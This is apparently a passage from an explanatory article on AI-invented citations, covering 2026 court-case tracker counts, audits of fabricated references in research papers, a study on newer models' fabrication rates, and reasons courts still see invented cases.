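The total more than tripled in 11 months, but the rate of new cases may be slowing. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

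Some of that decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the database held 712 at the end of December 2025. If the quarterly figures go by the date of each decision, Charlotin must have added about 230 earlier decisions after 2025 ended. Another 86 cases would bring the third quarter of 2026 level with the first, though the first quarter's count may also grow.

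The database also can't show which models fabricate most often. Of the 587 American entries involving a lawyer that Vaquill counted in October, 466 listed the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Among the rest, ChatGPT was the most common, with about 57 entries, but that may only reflect how many people use it. Between 30 and 40 entries named products sold specifically to lawyers, so output from specialised tools also needs checking.

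The counts also don't give a fabrication rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without problems or how many invented citations went unnoticed. Charlotin thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. Trackers differ in what they include. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British cases in October by counting suspected cases along with confirmed ones.

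### Invented references in research papers

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The number of references to works that don't exist rose sharply once researchers began using language models widely. A conservative estimate for 2025 alone is 146,932 such references.

A second audit, by Topaz and colleagues, found far fewer fabricated references. Tay reports that it checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and identified 4,046 as fabricated. The audit checked references that had a PMID, a number that identifies a record in the PubMed database. An invented paper has no PMID of its own, so this method probably misses most fabricated references, while a broader search risks counting real but badly written references as fabricated. The two audits also covered different fields and years, which may explain part of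 the difference in their results.

Both audits cover papers that people wrote with models from 2025 or earlier. They measure the fabrications that authors and editors missed, so their results depend on both how often models fabricate and how carefully people check.

### What the Stanford study found

Newer models seem to do much better. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, and estimated how much of each original effect remained. It counts a finding as expired if a fifth of the effect or less was left by September 2026.

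Twenty-two of the 50 findings had expired, including one about invented references, and another 17 had weakened. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited didn't exist. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, these rarely invented a reference, though some other models still did.

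The threshold for calling the finding "expired" is a fifth of 55%, or 11%, so a model could invent one reference in ten and still count as evidence that the problem had gone. The best models do better than that, and Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets their results as showing fabrication rates at or close to zero.

Related problems have lasted longer. Queen and Zou class invented package names and hallucinations about niche subjects as "weakened", meaning that more than a fifth of each effect remains. Churilov also found that newer models still invent some package names.

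### Why the courts still see invented cases

Courts dealt with well over a thousand cases of invented references in 2026. There are several reasons why this could happen even if the newest models hardly ever invent one.

One explanation is that the people in these cases often weren't using the newest models. Courts rule weeks or months after someone files a document, so many decisions from 2026 concern text from older models. About 59% of the American entries involve people representing themselves, who may be more likely to use a free product. This explanation is likely but hard to confirm, because the database seldom identifies the tool and doesn't have to identify the version.

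More people are also using AI for legal work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. That increase is too small to explain much by itself, and the survey didn't cover people without lawyers. But total use can grow much faster than the number of users. If models became one-fifth as likely to invent a citation while people used them for ten times as many filings, the number of invented citations would double.

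Better detection raises the count as well. Judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for invented cases, and organisations such as the Free Law Project offer free tools to check citations against court records. Charlotin finds cases partly through automated searches and referrals, which probably bring in more as the database becomes better known. So the count could have risen even if the number of invented citations in filings had stayed the same.

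Growing use and better detection both raise the count, so a real fall in late 2026 would be good evidence that something had improved, though not necessarily the models. Lawyers who have read about the fines may be checking their citations and deleting invented cases before filing, which would keep those cases out of the database.

The tasks also differ. Queen and Zou's prompts ask for a literature review, so a model can cite works it can recall well. Someone preparing a court filing often needs a decision that supports one particular argument, and no such decision may exist. This need is closer to the niche questions on which Queen and Zou found only partial improvement.

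Neither task requires the user to supply an invented name. A model that has stopped inventing references may still explain one that somebody else invented. For example, if a litigant copies "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" from one chatbot and asks another what the court decided, the same problem arises as with the Dock Hill strike.
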